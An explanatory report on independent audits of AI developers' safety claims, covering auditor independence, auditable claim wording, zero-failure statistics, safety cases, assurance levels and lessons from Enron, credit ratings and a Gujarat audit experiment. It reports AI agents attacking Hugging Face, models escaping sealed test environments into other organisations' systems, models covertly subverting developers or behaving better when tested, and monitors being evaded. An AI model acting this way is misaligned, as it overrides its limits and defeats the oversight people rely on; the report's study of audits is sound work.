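# Independent audits of AI safety claims: auditor independence, tamper-evident records and public review

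## What a third-party audit is

In a third-party audit, an organisation that belongs to neither a company nor its customers checks whether a claim the company has made is true and reports its findings. Accountants do this for financial statements, and testing laboratories for household appliances. The practice often starts after an accident. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces today's TÜV inspection bodies back to that association.

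AI companies publish safety claims in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and in longer risk reports. Most of the evidence stays inside the company, including training records, internal test results and models that the public cannot use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025. It found that most outside testers had only the access of an ordinary user, and that auditing, by the paper's demanding definition, did not yet exist for the leading developers.

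### Claims and who checks them

A safety claim is a falsifiable statement by a developer about a system's behaviour, its safeguards or the developer's own safety practices. OpenAI gave some examples in November 2026, when it listed four claims for an outside group to assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes them. One, about behaviour, is that the company's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Another, about safeguards, is that the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". A claim about practices might be that a developer never releases a model before outsiders have tested it. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify, because no observation could show it to be false.

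The value of a check to outsiders depends partly on the checker's independence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, distinguishes three types. In a first-party check, the organisation that provides something also examines it. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in it, as a hospital does when it tries out a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control.

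The same safety claim can have both an internal and a third-party review. In 2025 Anthropic released a report on sabotage risk, roughly the risk that its models' own misaligned actions help cause a catastrophe, along with two reviews of the report. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote the internal review, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote the third-party one. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern.

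Government bodies are hard to classify. ISO/IEC lists regulators as second parties, reasoning that they represent users, while ISO's draft standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025) lists government agencies as third parties. The label matters little, except when a government buys AI models for its own use and is therefore also a customer.

An auditor can be a third party without being fully independent. ISO/IEC uses "independence" to mean freedom from someone else's control, but readers of an audit also need the auditor to be free, in fact and in appearance, to reach and report unwelcome findings. A firm that no developer controls may still judge a developer leniently because it wants that developer's next contract.

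### Audits and their neighbours

ISO's draft describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. The organisation being audited is the auditee.

The nearest thing to this in AI so far is probably METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the argument that Claude Opus 4.6, then a new Anthropic model, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion. It also called several of the supporting subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments, and admitted that it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the earlier, 2025 report among the first audits at the lowest of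 their four assurance levels. An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence that an audit is designed to support; at the highest of the four, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the auditee. (METR staff are among the paper's co-authors, so this is not a wholly outside judgment.)

People often use "audit" for four other activities.

An evaluation tests a model and produces a measurement, whether or not anyone has made a claim about the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before release and had four business days to do it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An auditor can use an evaluation as evidence, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and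 safeguards. But an auditor can use a score to check a developer's claim only after someone has specified which score would make the claim true.

An incident investigation starts from an event and works backwards. After OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is useful, but it expressly excluded the claims in OpenAI's own incident report from its scope, so it is not an audit by the definition above.

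A certification ends with a formal statement by a third party that the auditee has met specified requirements. The standards body ANSI lists ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, as a standard that companies can certify against. This certificate covers how a company organises its work on AI, so a company could hold one while its newest model misbehaves.

A government inspection rests on public authority, but the closest American example in AI has little of it because developers take part voluntarily. Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) set up a framework under which they give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the framework as secretive.

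### From claim to publication

A reader who was not present for the audit relies on six things in turn: the claim, the criteria, the evidence, the finding, the record and the publication. If any one of them fails, the others do not make up for it, however strong they are.

A third-party audit is informative only if some finding could refute the claim being audited. If a company states that it develops its models responsibly, and an excellent auditor with unlimited access spends a year confirming it, the reader learns nothing, because no discovery could have led the auditor to the opposite conclusion. An audit of OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use could be informative, because a single attempt in the logs would refute it.

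Problems with an audit's criteria are harder to notice. Say a developer claims that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with making a pathogen. An auditor sends 1,000 such requests, and the model helps with 30. If nobody defined "reliably" beforehand, the company can call a 97% block rate a pass, and it would have said the same of 90%. This is presumably why ISO/IEC has the requirements set before the audit.

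In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in the original version of its review that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not assert that the risk was high. But a claim of very low risk without adequate support is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on it, even if the claim is clear and carefully written up.

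A finding is an auditor's conclusion about a claim, together with the evidence for it. An auditor can have the evidence and still not reach the conclusion. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and according to Koivula and Tlaie, it ignored signs of fraud when they appeared. Enron's investors would have been no worse off without an auditor, and arguably better off, because they would have known that nobody had checked.

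The record consists of the report and the audit file, which holds the auditor's plans, tests, evidence and judgments. Accountants call these workpapers. The record should first show what the auditor examined and when. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had two versions, one dated 11 February 2026 and another that METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed them in separate documents and identified each version by its date. Without those dates, a reader could easily apply a favourable review to a version the reviewers had never seen.

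A company may redact an audit report before publication, removing confidential or dangerous material. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded, in a report of 5 November, that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help competitors speed up their own research. That may well be right, but readers outside Anthropic can't check METR's conclusion against the redacted data and can only decide how far to trust METR.

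### Immutability and reviewability

Immutability and reviewability are important properties of an audit's results, and they are easily confused. Immutability means that nobody can alter, remove or backdate a recorded finding without detection. The auditor can still add corrections, but cannot overwrite the original. Reviewability means that people outside the audit can read, check and contest its findings.

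A report can be immutable without being reviewable, or the reverse. If an auditor signs a report and locks it in a vault under a tamper-evident seal, it is immutable, but outsiders can't read it to find the auditor's mistakes. Anyone can review a report on a public web page, but if its owner can edit the page, the owner can delete a sentence after a critic objects to it, or soften a harsh finding over a few months, and leave no proof of the original wording.

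Current practice in AI falls short on both tamper-evident records and public review, though in different places. METR publishes the earlier and later versions of a review side by side and explains the differences in an appendix, which is how corrections ought to work. But this is only a good habit, because METR runs its own website and, unless someone else kept a copy, readers depend on METR to leave the old file alone. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has an agreement with OpenAI that is weaker on public review. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public version will contain no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders will be unable to contest those results, even if the committee keeps a faithful copy.

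### Who does this work, and why 2026

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide according to one estimate quoted by NPR. The best known is METR, which Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce will spend six weeks there examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as intended. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company, with access to internal systems and staff, are called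 embedded evaluators. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. Commercial firms are entering the field too. The consultancy Accenture has a contract with Anthropic. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance, as its chief executive, Desai, discloses in *Schellman CEO* (2026).

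Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work out what standards AI audits should follow and to press for their adoption. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that AVERI is a think tank and does not intend to conduct audits itself. It has, however, tried out methods that auditors might use. In a pilot with Google, the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

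Outsiders had tested AI models for years, but the public took little notice until the summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened that summer, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and had got into other organisations' real systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* relates. An outsider who tests a finished product learns little about such events, because they happened during the companies' own testing, partly with models that nobody outside could use, and the companies held the logs.

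In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators in. At the end of that month six developers signed a White House accord centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The line between auditing and consulting is still blurred. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, which sounds closer to consulting. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme fell far short of the September promise.

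In early December the six signatories of the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

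## Claims precise enough to audit

The auditors that the six signatories hire will need claims they can test, and AI companies have published few of these. In *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to score 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers on whether an outsider could check each one using only the information released with it. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the setting in which the company ran the test.

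A sample of 61 is small, and Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept. But a larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, supports the same conclusion. It rated 412 claims from model cards (the fact sheets developers publish with their models) and from reports on HELM, a public set of benchmarks. On Mahule's scale, 38% of all the claims were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were.

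Developers could fix much of this without giving outsiders access to their systems. Clearer wording takes almost no effort, and a full description of a test usually reveals little about the model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already called for claims precise enough to be falsifiable, and argued that without them developers might neglect safety to get ahead of competitors.

### Rewriting a vague claim

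If a developer announces that its coding agent "respects the limits users set", no finding could clearly refute that claim. To be auditable, the claim would have to specify a system version, a measurable property, conditions, a threshold, a date and an agreed criterion.

An audit claim should name the whole configuration, not just the model, because the same model can behave differently with another system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), looser filters or more tools. For example, a claim could cover agent version 4.2 with the prompt, filters and tools in use on 1 November 2026. The date matters because companies keep changing these components. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

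The property has to be something that two people reading the same log would count the same way. The developer could list forbidden actions, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or using a password the user did not supply. The developer should also state whether an attempt counts if a safeguard blocks it. If the claim is about how the agent behaves, a blocked attempt probably should count.

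The conditions describe where the claim holds, for example on tasks drawn at random from those that customers gave the agent in October. For the threshold, "never" is tempting, but no finite number of tests can establish it. The developer settles for fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and the claim now reads:

> Agent version 4.2, as configured on 1 November 2026, takes a listed forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs on tasks drawn at random from October's customer tasks.

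The claim still lacks an agreed criterion, the rule that turns test results into a verdict. Before testing starts, the developer and the auditor might agree that the claim passes if the auditor finds no forbidden action in 3,000 runs. For accountants, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial results, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's intended readers. If the criteria fall short and the client will not change them, the accountant normally has to decline the job as an assurance engagement.

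Shared criteria matter even more for comparing companies. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about it. Anthropic reports scores for several of the relevant concepts but defines and measures them in its own way, so readers can't easily compare its scores with another developer's.

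A precise claim may also cover less than the vague one did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditable version covers only emails with attachments, sent in March 2026, under version 3 of a named policy. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand, through a server that the agent does not control. A reader who remembers only the original claim will think the audit also covered emails without attachments.

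Zhao also wants the claim to specify which records would settle it and who writes them. In the example, the agent's own log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, but the server's complete log holds no approval for it, so the claim is contradicted. For another email, the server's log is lost, so the verdict is "undecidable" and the auditor reports which record was missing.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

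One exception disproves a claim about every email, but testing a claim about a rate takes some statistics. If the coding agent takes a forbidden action in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it takes none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is about 37%, so 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence that the rate is lower than that. The chance drops below 5% at 2,995 runs.

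After *n* runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), which is about 0.05 when *pn* is 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate at or above the bound would complete all *n* runs without failing at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a claim that the rate is below the bound has a 95% chance of being true.

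One failure in 3,000 runs would not refute the claim, since the observed rate would still be well under 1 in 1,000. But it would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would have needed roughly 4,700 runs to support the claim. Seven or more failures would contradict it, because an agent that fails 1 run in 1,000 would have that many failures less than 5% of the time. One to six failures would neither support nor contradict the claim. Even an agent that fails only 1 run in 10,000 would not pass the zero-failure test about a quarter of the time.

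The auditor has to fix the number of runs in advance. The error rate rises above 5% if the auditor adds runs after a failure until the bound looks good enough, or repeats the whole test and reports only the batch without failures.

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the formula requires independent runs with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure. If the auditor runs 60 tasks 50 times each, and the agent does much the same thing every time it sees a given task, the runs are not independent. The 3,000 runs then carry little more information than 60, and the upper bound is closer to 1 in 20. The probability of failure also changes if the developer updates a filter halfway through.

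The tests must also resemble real use, and statistics can't show whether they do. The October tests may not include any tasks like those customers request in December, or any users deliberately trying to push the agent past its limits. The agent might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. In each case, a bound that is correct for the tests would be wrong for real use.

The auditor might also miss a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "no adverse events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the auditor's log review catches only half of the forbidden actions, the test needs about 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000.

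Even if all of this goes well, an agent that does a million runs a day could take almost 1,000 forbidden actions a day, and the claim would still be true.

### Safety cases

Somebody therefore has to explain why the test result shows that the agent is safe enough to use. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, found that the companies usually published test results, often quite strong ones, without explaining why those results indicated safety.

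Safety engineers write the step down in a document called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The evidence must show that the safety requirements are the right ones and that the system meets them. Safety cases began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes their spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and now AI.

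For the coding agent, the top claim might be that customers can let it work on their code unwatched. Two smaller claims would support it, that the agent attempts a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs and that a monitoring program blocks at least 99% of attempts. The 3,000 clean runs are evidence about the agent, and a trial with planted attempts is evidence about the monitor. Multiplying the attempt rate by the share of attempts the monitor misses leads to the conclusion that a forbidden action succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs.

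An assessor should object to this multiplication even if both sets of tests were flawless, because it assumes that the monitor blocks the agent's real attempts as often as it blocks the planted ones. If the agent tries something forbidden mainly when the action looks harmless, the monitor may miss most of its attempts.

An independent safety assessor's job is to find such gaps. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), from a group supported by British engineering societies, has the assessor begin by judging how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The assessor should not simply take the risk figure from the safety case, because a badly flawed case could give a tiny figure for a dangerous system.

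This judgment determines how many strands of the argument the assessor examines, how deeply and by what methods. In a light assessment they might check that the calculations and test results look plausible, while in a rigorous one they would redo the calculations by a different method and examine how the developer designed and ran the tests. The working group considers full coverage typical for complex, novel or high-risk systems, which seem to include frontier AI. The developer may comment on the assessor's report before it is final but may not veto it or require changes. IET's *What is Independent Safety Assurance* advises assessors not to help write the safety case, since that could compromise their independence.

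A safety case can be wrong even when an independent adviser has approved it. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The official inquiry, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers. According to the inquiry's findings, reported in The Independent, QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading its reports or checking the work properly.

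### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thoroughly an auditor checked a claim. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, which the IAASB defines by the risk that the auditor passes a materially wrong claim (one wrong enough to matter to the people relying on it). For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion on the claim. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they noticed anything that suggests a material error.

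Under reasonable assurance, the auditor must examine the developer's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent and catch its own errors, and must do more than ask staff about them. In the coding example, this might mean checking that the logging system records every forbidden action. Under limited assurance, the auditor need only consider the process the developer used to arrive at its claim. But if something suggests a material error, the auditor must investigate until they can settle the matter.

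"Limited assurance" can mean anything from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, according to AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, part of the Australian version of the standard. A reader therefore learns little from the label alone and needs to see the list of what the auditor did.

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

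| Level | Time and access | Could catch | Could miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company hides; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
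| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

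An AAL-1 auditor could carry out the 3,000 runs on the coding agent, but would largely have to take the developer's word that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor would verify this. An auditor would probably need AAL-3 to be confident that the developer was not also running an undisclosed version with fewer safeguards. AAL-4 is for readers, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty, who assume that the developer will cheat if it can. It would rely partly on hardware attestation, in which a processor produces a signed record of the program and data it ran.

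The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for them. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-1 is a low bar, and the paper concedes that some other fields would not call such work an audit. Its sample AAL-1 conclusion, that in three weeks of testing the auditor "found no evidence" of a particular danger, has the same negative form as limited assurance.

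In January 2026 the paper predicted that AAL-2 would become practicable by the middle of the year. Apollo Research's planned four months inside OpenAI would be long enough for an AAL-2 audit, but that level also requires the auditor to look at the company's practices more broadly. The two highest levels are still theoretical. The paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at the least and AAL-4 as infeasible for now, and suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Both depend on technology that is not ready, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model.

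The entries under "could catch" are also predictions, not measured detection rates. Zhao, whose method is equally untested, suggests planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often the auditor reaches the right verdict. The same experiment would suit the AALs.

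## Independence: lessons from finance and safety inspection

Planting known violations would show whether an auditor can find a problem, but not whether the auditor would report a real one to a client that could switch auditors. Accountants and safety inspectors have faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and have got it wrong several times, with serious consequences.

### In fact and in appearance

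The international ethics code for accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means that auditors reach their conclusions free of any influence that compromises their judgment. Independence in appearance means that they avoid circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that their integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

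An auditor who owns shares in the auditee may still report every failure honestly, and one with no ties to the auditee may go easy on a company they admire. Regulators cannot observe an auditor's motives, so they mostly judge by circumstances. Under the rules of the SEC, the US regulator of securities markets, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. Even an honest shareholder fails this test. That may seem unfair, but readers of a favourable report could not tell this auditor from a biased one.

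IESBA sorts the threats to independence into five kinds:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the auditor, who might own shares in the developer.
- Self-review: the auditor has to judge their own earlier work, such as a monitoring system they helped the developer build.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position, for example by lobbying for a law that the developer wants.
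- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic, as when the developer's head of safety used to lead the audit team.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor, as when the developer threatens to replace them over a disputed finding.

If a threat is too serious, the accountant has to remove its cause, reduce it with a safeguard such as a review by another firm, or turn down the work. The SEC's principles, which Munter (2022) lists, also cover an auditor acting as the client's manager or employee, which is not one of the five named threats.

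### Choosing, paying, dismissing and hiring

Many of these threats arise because the auditee may have the power to choose, pay and dismiss the auditor, and to hire them later. A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the other three intact.

A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. It never has to ask for leniency, because auditors know that a reputation for leniency brings in work.

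A company that pays its auditor can offer too little for a proper job or make the fee depend on the result. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) bans result-dependent fees for audits. It also acknowledges that any fee negotiated with and paid by the client creates a self-interest threat. It allows such fees because users of financial statements generally accept them, but it limits how much a firm can depend on one client. If a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

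A client's power to dismiss its auditor can influence an audit even if the client never uses it. An audit firm with one very large client may soften a finding before the client has complained.

The prospect of a later job with the auditee affects individual auditors more than their firms. An auditor who hopes to work there next year has a reason to be agreeable now, even if the audit firm's finances are sound. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in both directions. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and contracts to include standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

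### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, the energy company that Arthur Andersen audited, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Partnerships run by its finance chief had helped keep debts and losses out of its accounts.

The Congressional Research Service (2002) asked whether Andersen's extensive consulting work for Enron had compromised its independence. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Some of the other work was advice on Enron's partnerships, for which Andersen earned $5.7 million, so it was auditing arrangements it had helped to design. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters. In February 2001 Andersen's partners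 discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

An investigation for Enron's board concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional duties and had not alerted the board to weak internal controls over the partnerships. In CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), an Andersen partner dismissed this as a "self-review" meant to shift blame away from Enron's leaders. This was a reasonable objection to the investigators' independence, but the U.S. Senate's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* blamed both Andersen and the board. It found that the board had failed to ensure the auditor's independence by letting Andersen do internal auditing and consulting while also serving as the outside auditor.

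Nobody knows how much the consulting fees from Enron influenced Andersen's audit, but the audit fees alone were large enough that Andersen would not want to lose Enron as a client.

Andersen, which also faced prosecution for destroying Enron documents, lost its clients and collapsed in 2002. That July the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a body to inspect audit firms and tightened the rules on independence. The rules bar an auditor from selling an audit client any of ten other kinds of service, which FindLaw says include bookkeeping, valuation and internal auditing. The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave a client after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A committee of the board, not the managers, now appoints the auditor and sets the fee.

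These rules ended most of the consulting work that auditors did for the companies they audited, and made auditors somewhat more independent of the managers. But the company still chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. The US government had officially recognised certain agencies since 1975, and many financial regulations relied on their ratings. In the years before the 2008 crash, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in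 2006 were later downgraded.

Competition did not make credit ratings more accurate, because the agencies' customers were banks that wanted high ratings. Official recognition kept demand for the ratings steady but did little to keep them accurate. Scholl argues that the agencies had no reason to behave differently. Being strict would have lost them business immediately, while the penalties for laxity were about a decade away and too small to threaten the firms. Standard & Poor's settled for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017.

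Scholl offers this as a warning against proposals to have government-licensed private auditors compete for AI developers' business. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors innovate. An auditor who gets work by lottery does have little reason to develop better tests, unless something else rewards good work. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law called for a study first, and the SEC never set up such a system.

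### The Gujarat experiment

Enron's auditor and the rating agencies depended on their clients and failed, but these cases can't show that the dependence caused the failures. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of such dependence in a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

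Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Auditors were evidently skipping measurements and reporting numbers they had not measured.

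The sample included all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the old rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
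| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Technical staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not where. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

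Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. This clustering is suspicious because an auditor inventing a number would presumably choose one that passed without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

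The new rules reduced this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Hiring better auditors does not explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more violations at the plants under the new rules.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator punished mainly extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the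 limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules influence the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later, and reported pollution at plants under the new rules then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step, and something else might have changed at the same time.

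They argue that each part of the package depends on the others. Back-checks are a weak deterrent while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

They believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, and they cite two studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

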